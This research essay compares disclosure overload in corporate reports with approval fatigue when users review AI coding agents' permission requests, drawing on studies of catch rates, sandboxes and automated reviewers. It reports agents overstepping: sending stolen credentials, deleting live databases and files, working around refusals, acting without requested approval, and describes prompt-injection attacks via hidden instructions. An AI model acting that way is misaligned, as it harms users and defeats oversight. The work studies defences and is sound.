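Miller, You and Zhang, and Loughran and McDonald all measured how long or how difficult a report was. None of them separated important facts from trivial ones, so their results don't directly test the Court's claim about trivia.

Other researchers have come somewhat closer by studying repetition and boilerplate, and Dyer and colleagues review several of their studies. One found that share prices reflected information less efficiently when reports were repetitive. Another, on companies in many countries, linked boilerplate to shares that were harder to trade and attracted fewer analysts and large investors. A third found that share prices reacted less when managers had barely updated their discussion of the company's results. This may not indicate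 harm, since investors have little to react to if nothing has changed. Repetition also differs from triviality, because a company may state its most important risk three times and a pointless detail only once.

In their earlier draft, Dyer and colleagues tested whether the new text contained information that was new to investors. The risk factors seemed to, since longer ones were associated with more trading and with price movements around the filing date. The text on fair value and internal controls did not appear to, and these two topics account for about 6,500 of the 8,600 words of growth across the three topics. The text on internal controls is also highly standardised, with 87% of its words in sentences that contain boilerplate.

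Some of that text might still be worth having. A statement that a company's controls are working doesn't move prices if everyone expected it, but investors would want to know if it were missing. The test also doesn't measure harm. Readers who recognise a standard passage on internal controls can skip it in a second, so even 2,000 words of it do little damage if everyone skips them. D'Adduzio counted immaterial amounts, which is closer to measuring trivia than what these studies did, and found only mixed evidence that investors were more uncertain after reading them.

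The clearest evidence that trivia can harm a decision comes from laboratory experiments. Psychologists have found that irrelevant facts weaken the influence of relevant ones, which they call the dilution effect. Hackenbrack (1992) tested it on auditors, who had to judge a client's exposure to fraudulent reporting. The auditors gave less extreme judgments when irrelevant details accompanied the relevant ones, even though they could still read both. A shareholder might similarly notice the chief executive's new job but give it less weight because it comes with a dozen harmless facts about the buyer. This differs from the harm the Court described, because the important fact isn't buried. The effect also involves a handful of facts and a single judgment, so it doesn't show how a shareholder would fare with 80 pages.

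## Do people stop reading when an AI agent asks too often?

It is easier to test whether people make bad decisions about an AI agent's requests than about annual reports. A researcher can plant a request that any attentive user should refuse, then count how many people approve it.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example of an ordinary request from OpenAI's Codex. The user had told Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in a file outside the project folder. Codex asked permission to run a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, changed the word, and searched the file to show the result. One of the possible answers was to approve the script and let Codex use `sed -i`, the command that edits the file, without asking again. To answer well, the user has to stop what they are doing, read the whole line, and check that it changes nothing else.

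### How many requests arrive?

Coding agents differ in when they ask for approval. In its manual setting, Claude Code asks based mainly on the kind of action. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local programs without asking. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, Codex asks when it needs to do something outside the sandbox, such as reach the internet.

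*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions that Codex took inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720, or about one in 14, would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

To estimate the number of requests in a session, we also need to know how many actions agents take in one. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to share their logs. The agents took about 2 million actions, such as reading a file or running a command, which comes to about 110 per session. More than 45% were shell commands, or about 50 per session.

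An agent that asked about one action in 14 would therefore interrupt the user about eight times in an average session, and one that asked about every shell command would interrupt about 50 times. For comparison, the users typed about 13 messages per session. The number of requests under Claude Code's manual setting is harder to estimate, because it runs read-only commands without asking but also asks about file edits. Some sessions are far longer than average, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* mentions users who would have had to answer hundreds of requests in one session.

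### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's requests for approval. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that this approval rate was 97% by August. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests that many users click yes by reflex, which it attributes to approval fatigue, the decline in a user's attention as requests accumulate.

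But a perfectly attentive user would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were harmless. If five requests in every 1,000 are dangerous, a user who reads everything and refuses only those five approves 99.5% of requests, only half a percentage point less than a user who approves everything without reading. OpenAI's automated reviewer, a model that checks an agent's actions in place of the user, doesn't get tired, yet it approved 713 of the 720 actions in OpenAI's sample, or 99%. Claude Code's users refuse more often than that, although they may see riskier requests.

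A better measure is the catch rate, the share of harmful or unauthorised actions that a reviewer refuses when asked to approve them. It can't be worked out from the approval rate. A user who approves 97% of requests refuses 30 in every 1,000, but if five of those 1,000 are dangerous, the user could still approve all five.

The rise from 93% to 97% doesn't show that fatigue got worse, either. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the two figures. It also released new models in between, so users may have had less to object to.

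Anthropic points out that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3% of requests for individual actions. The plan rejections show that users are willing to say no. But a plan gives them much more to disagree with than a command like `npm test` does, and someone may reject a plan just to have one step changed. Even users who read every request carefully would probably reject plans more often than individual actions.

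### One dangerous command

To measure the catch rate, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one approval request, and the research company recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

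Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Auto mode, Claude Code's automated reviewer, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic's figures also show how often the two agreed:

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved the command | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. Auto mode's catch rate did not change with session length.

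This experiment comes closer to testing the Court's claim about readers than the research on annual reports does. The testers saw one important item among many routine ones, and their decision about it was clearly right or wrong. In the annual-report research, You and Zhang had to infer investors' mistakes from a year of share prices.

The drop from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence than it looks. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the researchers chose when to show the command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who got past 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest, and they may have read carelessly from the start.

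The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own code and a bad command threatened nothing they cared about. A developer with a live customer database might check commands more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic was also testing its own product. It published the results in the announcement that made auto mode the default on several plans, so it had an interest in showing that people review requests badly. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't easily judge how obvious the danger was.

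### Why did most testers miss it early on?

Even early in a session, about 83% of the testers who saw the dangerous command approved it. If testers had kept refusing it 17% of the time throughout, they would have refused about 179 commands instead of 143, and would still have approved about 874. The build-up of requests during the session therefore explains only a small part of why testers approved the dangerous command.

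Some testers may already have been in the habit of clicking yes when the study began, for example because they had spent a year answering coding agents' requests. Others may have trusted the agent, or may not have understood the command.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the earlier research on phones and web browsers. Studies of Android phones found that people had limited attention to, and understanding of, requests to approve what an app may access. Studies of browser warnings found that a warning's appearance affects how people respond. People also pay less attention to a warning after seeing it many times, which psychologists call habituation. Anderson and colleagues (2015), cited by Wu and colleagues, studied this with brain scans.

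Habituation could explain why the testers got worse, but someone who doesn't understand a request may approve it the first time they see it. Requests from coding agents are harder to understand than permission requests on a phone. A phone request is for access to a known resource, such as the camera, while an agent's request is to run a command it has just chosen, so the user has to work out what the command does and whether it fits the task.

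*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that a request sometimes doesn't contain enough information for the user to judge it. For example, a request to upload a file called `notes.txt` may look harmless unless the user knows that the agent copied a password into it ten minutes earlier. Even a fresh, attentive user could easily approve it. This probably doesn't explain the results of Anthropic's experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous, but it could add to the mistakes people make in real work.

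### Reviewers over seven months

Attention may also decline over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents during 2025. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and a reviewer can approve it, comment on it or ask for changes. The reviewers approved 27.9% of pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from an average of 1.01 per review to 0.79.

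Yu and colleagues think habit explains the rise in approvals better than reviewers learning that the agents' work was good. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Later pull requests were no smaller than earlier ones. The reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The increase also followed each reviewer's own experience more closely than the calendar, which is evidence that it didn't come only from improvements in the agents.

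Still, Yu and colleagues did not measure the quality of the agents' code. A reviewer who has correctly learned to trust an agent would also approve more and comment less.

In a follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) looked for signs of habit in the wording of the same 400 reviewers' comments. They checked whether the comments became more repetitive, became less specific or contained fewer suggestions, and found no reliable change in any of these directions. This weakens the case for habit somewhat, because we might expect a bored reviewer to write worse comments. But the reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and the wording of the remaining ones can't show how carefully they read the code they didn't comment on.

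Even the most experienced reviewers approved pull requests outright less than half the time. Reviewing a pull request differs from answering an approval request because the reviewer sees the finished change and can choose when to review it. Reviewers took a median of 3.9 hours to respond in the first half of their reviews and 13.5 hours in the second half. An agent that asks permission can't continue until its user answers, so the user has more reason to hurry.

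### What a repeated yes means

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 about how they answer agents' requests. They then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think that figure is probably an underestimate.

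One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring after seeing many similar requests. Another complained that having to click every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third interviewee often approved requests without much thought because of deadlines.

These people may still have read some requests. In the survey, 76.6% said they checked a request more carefully if it would let the agent write or delete files or gain greater control of the computer, and 63.6% said they did so if the request was unexpected. This is a sensible way to save effort if dangerous requests are easy to spot at a glance. But most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a command that should have stood out, so people may be worse at spotting them than they think.

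Salerno and colleagues conclude that products shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. A user who has approved the same command ten times may have checked it each time and found it safe, or may have stopped looking after the second. A product that uses past approvals to decide what to allow could therefore start allowing commands that the user approved only out of fatigue. Some repeated approvals probably do reflect earned trust, since 31.8% of the survey respondents said they supervised an agent less closely once it had shown itself to be reliable. Response time might help distinguish fatigue from trust, but a quick yes to a familiar, harmless command is also reasonable.

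Users may also see less point in reading requests if they think that refusing one only makes the agent try another route. One interviewee refused several of Codex's requests while debugging a program. After a while Codex stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals.

### Ways to avoid being asked

Many users have arranged to get fewer requests. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a standing permission for shell commands by June 2026. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed any command that runs a program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can also delete files. The share of users with standing permissions was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

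A quarter of interactive sessions started in the setting that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users had used that setting or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar shortcuts inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of users allowed every command beginning with "python". One user's settings always allowed a command that starts a new Codex session in its unrestricted mode. These users worked at a company that builds AI agents, so ignorance of the technology is unlikely to be the main reason for the shortcuts.

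Experienced users are also more likely to turn the requests off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code work without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something went wrong. That may work well when an agent goes wrong slowly, but a user can't interrupt a deletion that takes less than a second.

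These figures are from before auto mode became the default for new terminal sessions on every Claude Code plan (*Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, 2026). Now that an automated reviewer is the default, a user tired of requests has less reason to turn off the checks entirely.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* shows what can happen without any checks. It analyses 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing files. In 158, somebody had suffered harm. Another 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness not yet shown to cause harm. The harm was often serious, such as a wiped drive or a leaked password. Where the reports recorded whether the user could undo the damage, 40% of cases involved permanent loss.

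The user's review, or the lack of it, was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of these, the agent had automatic approval for its actions. In 31, a request lacked the information the user needed to make an informed decision (some reports involved both). One Cursor user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

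These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody knows how many sessions used it without trouble. They may also understate the role of inattention, because people who complain that an agent deleted their files may be less willing to add that they approved the request without reading it. The agents contributed to more of the reported incidents than users did. The model's mistakes played a part in 168, and weak protections in the surrounding software played a part in 218.

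### When do developers want to be asked?

Many developers who review code carefully still approve some types of action without close review, so general carelessness doesn't explain why people do this. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how they review the code that agents write and the actions that agents ask to take. Of the 105 who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference too small to rule out chance.

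The developers were somewhat more careful about sensitive actions. 21% often let an agent read passwords and other sensitive files without close review, compared with 36% for access to the internet or outside services. Those who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the old and new code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without looking. Wu and colleagues suggest that such a comparison, unlike a bare command, gives people something concrete to check.

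Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users may both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Developers working on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported approving requests less carefully than others did for six of the seven types of action.

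These answers are self-reports, and they don't show that anyone made a mistake, because approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be sensible. The survey also didn't count how many requests each developer received, so it can't show whether those who got more read less. It does suggest that warning people about the danger isn't enough to make them read.

The developers did want agents to check with them in some situations. About 65% wanted a check before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted one when their instructions were ambiguous. Their preferences partly reflected past problems with agents. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent went beyond what they asked for, 59% wanted the agent to check before departing from its original plan, compared with 34% of the others.

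Many of today's approval requests come when users have little reason to step in. The developers most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%). Only 34% had stepped in because the agent was about to run a risky or destructive command. A rule based on the type of command will stop the agent before a harmless test but not when it misreads an instruction, so a user can answer dozens of requests without being asked the one question that would have helped.

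## Do fewer or clearer requests lead to better decisions?

If users approve carelessly because they get too many requests, they should decide better when they get fewer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this in August 2026 with 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as searching an inbox and booking a ride to the airport. The day's tasks required 11 of these actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for: calling the airport to confirm the flight, adding $12 of travel insurance, buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet, announcing the trip publicly, reading the user's bank transactions, and reading the user's private messages.

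One group approved or refused every action. A second group had an automated reviewer, which let eight required actions go ahead and passed the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, on to the participants. Before the day began, a third group set standing rules for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. For each kind, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it.

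| Who decided | Requests per user | Overreach blocked | Time spent deciding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| An automated reviewer, then the user | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| The user's standing rules, then the user | 10.9 | about 40% | 129 seconds, including setting the rules |

Comparing the first two groups is the cleaner test of whether fewer requests restore attention, because both saw all seven cases of overreach with the same descriptions. The automated reviewer removed only harmless requests, so overreach made up seven of the ten remaining requests instead of seven of 18. Participants with the reviewer still approved 46% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the group that answered every request. With groups of 44 and 34 people, this difference could easily be due to chance, but the results show no sign of the improvement we would expect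 if routine requests had been wearing people out.

Perhaps 18 requests, which participants answered in less than two and a half minutes, were too few to tire anyone. In Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command, the testers' catch rate was low from the start but lowest after 50 or more requests. We therefore can't infer from Yan's result what would happen if someone who answers 200 requests a day got 20 instead. The result does suggest that giving people a short list made up mostly of overreaching requests isn't enough to make them refuse those requests.

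Overreach also isn't necessarily harmful. In the first group, 88% approved the call to the airport, and many may have been glad of it. Excluding that call, the first group approved 32% of the overreach and the second group 40%, so the call doesn't explain why the shorter list failed to help.

### Rules that say "ask"

The group with standing rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that answered every request, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 to 32 points. This is surprising, because fatigue doesn't affect a rule. But 114 of the group's 140 rules, or 81%, were set to "ask", which postpones the decision until the action comes up. The rules by themselves blocked only 31 of the 245 instances of overreach and allowed 15. The participants received the other 199 as requests and approved 133 of them, or 67%.

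Most of the damage came from participants approving each of the seven actions more often than either of the other groups did, not from the few firm rules. If they had refused those 199 requests as often as the first group did, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, roughly the same as that group.

Yan's experiment can't show why. People who had just set rules may have felt that they had already made the important decisions, or they may have taken a request as a sign that the agent was behaving properly. Part of the difference in approval rates may come from who received the requests, since the strictest participants chose "never" and had nothing left to refuse. But that can't explain why the group as a whole stopped less overreach, even counting its automatic blocks.

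Before the simulated day, Yan asked these participants about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant had said that the agent should never do such a thing, and later received a request to do it because the rule was "ask". They approved 24 of the 56 requests. They may have had good reasons to change their minds when they saw the details, but they may also have given in to requests that they would have done better to rule out earlier.

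Participants had reason to choose "ask". A single rule on deletion has to cover both a duplicate file and an old work record, and the participants' "never" rules blocked 11 actions that the tasks required. For private information, "never" would have blocked all the overreach and no required actions, but the 23 of 35 participants who chose "ask" could not have known that in advance. Yan suggests letting users write narrower rules, such as one that allows messages to a particular person, and giving them a few seconds to cancel a reversible action before it goes ahead.

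Such rules also need software that can tell which actions they cover. Yan had a language model sort 120 software tools by what they do, then simulated a "never" rule for each kind of action. The rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped, and stopped 4% that they should have left alone.

The study had two main weaknesses besides its short session. Nothing real was at stake, so people may have approved a $25 lounge pass more readily than they would with their own money. Assignment also wasn't fully random, because Yan assigned the first 100 people at random and then recruited more for the group with standing rules alone. Among the people assigned at random, that group had only 16 members, but it still blocked 25 points less overreach than the group that answered every request.

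### The same request with more information

Requests can also be made easier to judge. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a study from November 2026, changed what each request showed but kept the number of requests the same. Each of its 80 volunteers reviewed 12 requests, six harmless and six that would have broken the user's instructions.

In one scenario, the user tells the agent to check suppliers' invoices and send an outside auditor only the totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions that lead the agent to copy individual invoice lines into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, so the request looks harmless.

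Twenty people used each version of the request. The first version had only a short description of the action, and the second added technical details, such as the exact file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instructions and a full chronological log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but arranged them around the action's consequence. The user's restriction came first, followed by a statement that the file came from the raw invoice lines and would go to the auditor. Participants could open the log entries behind this statement, and had to decide for themselves whether the action broke the restriction.

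| What the request showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Technical details as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Instructions and full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from adding information, and the benefit of rearranging it is uncertain. After adjustment for differences such as the type of task, the fourth version reduced harmful approvals by an estimated 7.9 points compared with the third, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, participants approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either version.

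More information per request can therefore help, even if more requests do not. The people who saw the full log had much more to read and rated the work as more demanding, yet they approved fewer harmful requests than those who saw a single sentence. The extra facts all concerned the decision at hand, and some decisions were impossible to get right without those facts. A limit on the length of requests would have removed the information that helped most.

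But the extra reading takes time. At the speeds in this experiment, 50 short requests would take about 14 minutes to answer, and 50 of the fourth kind would take nearly 28. Eight of the fourth kind would take less than five minutes. Detailed requests are probably practical only if there are few of them, since someone who gets 50 is likely to start skimming.

The experiment was also unusual in that half of the requests were harmful. People who expect harmful requests that often will look harder than people who rarely meet them, and may also refuse too much. Suppose instead that five in every 1,000 requests are harmful and the rates in the experiment still apply. A user with the fourth version would catch about four of the five and refuse about 141 harmless requests. A user with the short description would catch about two and refuse about 83 harmless requests. The difference in harmless refusals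 could be due to chance, but even the lower number would be intolerable in daily work.

A summary of consequences also depends on software that can find them. The software behind the fourth version detected 89% of violations in a separate test. When it misses one, the user may see a clear and reassuring account of a harmful action. Shareholders would face the same problem with a bad summary of a proxy statement. In earlier work by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, cited in the study, a display that helped people find an agent's errors faster also gave them more false confidence.

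### Approving a plan

Asking the user to approve a whole plan also reduces the number of requests. In Anthropic's figures, Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. A plan shows what the agent is trying to achieve, so the user can notice that it has misunderstood the task, which is the most common reason developers step in. The user also makes the decision while still thinking about the task.

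A plan must be detailed enough to reveal a mistake. Anthropic describes an incident in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project). The agent set out to delete branches on the remote server, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A plan to "delete old branches" would not have exposed this misunderstanding unless it also named the remote server.

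Other actions can't appear in any plan, because the agent decides on them only after something goes wrong. In another incident, an agent got a login error and began searching the computer for other credentials. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that users can't grant every permission in advance because new goals arise while the agent works. It suggests finding the ambiguous parts of a task and asking about them during planning, so that fewer questions interrupt the user later.

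A few well-placed checks during the work may also be better than a single check at the end, when an early mistake might already have spoiled the later steps. In an experiment with 48 people, *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that confirming an agent's progress at intermediate points cut task completion time by 13.5% compared with the older approach of confirming everything at the end, and 81% of participants strongly preferred it. This is a reason not to reduce requests to the minimum, though the result concerns speed and preference rather than harm.

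It is still unclear how much harm plan approval prevents. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the rejected plans would have caused damage, so the 39% doesn't measure how often reviewers catch harmful plans. To measure that, researchers would have to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as Anthropic did with single commands.

### Limiting what the agent can reach

A sandbox reduces requests by making many actions safe enough to run without approval. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that a sandbox had cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. As in Codex, the agent needs approval only to go beyond the sandbox's limits, for example to reach the internet. A user who would otherwise have answered 50 requests would answer eight, few enough that it would be practical to make each one detailed. Anthropic doesn't report whether people answered the remaining requests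 more carefully.

Unlike an approval request, a sandbox can protect users who have been fooled. In an exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code instructions that looked like routine work. One step told the agent to read the colleague's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Anthropic ran the instructions 25 times, and the agent sent the credentials in 24 of them. Checking whether the action matched the user's wishes would not have helped, because the user had apparently asked for it. A sandbox that blocked the outside address or denied the agent access to the credentials would have stopped the theft whatever the user had approved.

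But the limits have to be in the right place. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, could contact only approved internet addresses, including Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get the agent to upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account, using an account key contained in the file. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was approved. *Reframing LLM Agent Security* describes a more damaging case from July 2025, when an agent made by Replit deleted a live company database. Its sandbox was too loose and let it change live systems during development work.

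Sandboxes also limit what the agent can do, and they don't protect the files inside them. Anthropic calls them safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability and many tasks need the internet. Users who tire of this may gradually loosen the limits. Of the 21 products that *Reframing LLM Agent Security* examined in April 2026, only two had any way to tighten limits again.

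### Letting another model decide

Automated review reduces requests the most. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those in the project without review. According to Anthropic, a model checks nearly every other action in two stages. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the same information at greater length. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. After a block, the agent looks for a safer method, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

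In Anthropic's tests, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. The second figure is a rough estimate, since it represents only about nine actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

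Auto mode did far better than the 1,053 testers who saw a planted dangerous command, but the setting of that experiment was artificial. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session. It found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

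This comparison favours auto mode, but users chose their own settings, so those in auto mode may have been more experienced or doing safer work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say what share of all sessions its system flagged in each setting. If it flagged 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the reported rates would mean 63 seriously harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode. We have no evidence that the flagging was this uneven, but without those shares we can't calculate how often harm occurred across all sessions.

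### What automated reviewers miss

Simon Willison, a software developer who has long warned about the security of AI agents, responded to these results in August 2026. He accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but noted that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. He was more worried about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the agent in something it reads, such as a web page.

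Anthropic had commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test this, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without permission checks, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of this result. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. He described an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files before running the package's tests, using a program that secretly steals data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could catch this, and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

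In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a similar weakness. They gave an agent ordinary requests, such as running a project's deployment tool, but hid code in the tool that deleted or overwrote an important file. With auto mode, 62.7% of these tasks ended in harm, compared with 71.6% when the same agent model ran without any approval. The test used other companies' models as both agent and reviewer, so it doesn't measure how auto mode performs with Anthropic's models. But it shows that automated reviewers, like people, can struggle to judge a command like `python3 setup.py`, which doesn't reveal what the code will do.

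Wu, Chen and colleagues ran each command in a sandbox first and gave the reviewer a short report of what it had changed. If the reviewer objected, the software undid the changes. When they used this method in Claude Code with the same models, the share of tasks ending in harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9%.

The report also reduced false alarms. For every dangerous task, the researchers had made a harmless version with the same request and command but different code. In their own test setup, a reviewer without the report blocked 61.8% of these harmless versions, and a reviewer with it blocked 1.0%. The report reduced both missed dangers and false alarms, whereas stricter review would have reduced harm only by blocking more harmless work. A report like this might help people too, although the researchers did not test that. The method also has limits, because software can't undo an email once it has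 left the sandbox.

### Who keeps control?

The other objection to automated review is that users lose control over decisions that are theirs to make. Michael and Roesner examined 21 proposed permission systems, mostly from academic research, and five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. They found that the commercial agents often made users choose between frequent requests and an automated reviewer that they couldn't inspect and had little control over.

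Some settings also gave users less control than they appeared to. In May and June 2026, the Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but the chatbot created a draft email without asking even when the setting was on. When Michael and Roesner asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked about every action that came under a permission, and users could not approve any in advance. Its agent mode used a remote browser for which users could not set any permissions.

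Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 academic proposals: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement by ordinary software instead of a model's judgement. None had all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, whereas most of the commercial agents did.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security* argues that better models won't remove the need for people, because some decisions depend on facts that only the user knows. For example, a reviewer can't tell whether a user minds sharing a document with a particular colleague if the user has never mentioned it. The paper also cites as evidence that all 21 products it examined in April 2026 kept people involved in security decisions. That evidence became weaker four months later, when Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans. The argument about missing facts still holds, but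 it shows only that users must express their wishes somehow, not that they must approve each action.

Users of auto mode can list the systems they trust and add rules about what to block. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. More control means more rules to write, though. When Yan's participants had to set four rules, 16 of the 35 answered "ask" to every one. The group of 35 felt about as much in control as the other groups did, although it had blocked the least overreach.

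## When does asking less often catch more harm?

An agent that asks less often will carry out some harmful actions without asking the user. It can still prevent more harm overall if the user, with fewer requests to answer, refuses enough of the harmful ones.

Suppose a low threshold shows the user every harmful action, and a high threshold shows only a share of them, *s*. Since the catch rate is the share of those that the user refuses, the high threshold stops more harm when

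*s* × catch rate under the high threshold > catch rate under the low threshold

If the catch rate is the same under both thresholds, the high one can't catch more harm, because *s* can't exceed 1. A user whose attention never falls should therefore get the longer list, at least if reading it has no other downside. The avalanche argument works only if the longer list reduces attention so much that the user catches fewer harmful actions, even though the list shows more of them.

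### Ten harmful actions in a thousand

Say an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. Under a "might" rule, the agent asks about anything the user might consider important, so it makes 600 requests, including all 10 harmful actions. Under a "would" rule, modelled on the standard the Supreme Court adopted, it makes only 40. We can borrow two catch rates from Anthropic's experiment with planted commands: 17% for requests early in a session and 5% for those after 50 or more.

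| Rule | Requests | Harmful actions among them | Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Might" | 600 | 10 | 5% | 0.5 |
| "Would", sorting well | 40 | 8 | 17% | 1.36 |
| "Would", sorting badly | 40 | 2 | 17% | 0.34 |

The "would" rule stops more harm than the "might" rule only if it picks out at least three of the ten harmful actions, because the break-even share is 5/17, or about 29%. It stops nearly three times as much harm if it picks out eight, but less than the "might" rule if it picks out only two. Even in the best case, more than eight of the ten harmful actions go ahead.

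The borrowed rates only illustrate the comparison, since nobody has tested these two rules, and the result depends heavily on them. A user under the "might" rule also starts fresh. If that user catches 17% of the harmful actions among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, the average is 6%, and the "would" rule has to include four of the ten harmful actions to catch more. If the catch rate falls only from 17% to 12%, the "would" rule has to include eight. In Yan's experiment with a simulated day of 18 actions, people with the shorter list caught slightly less than the others, so no value of *s* would have been high enough.

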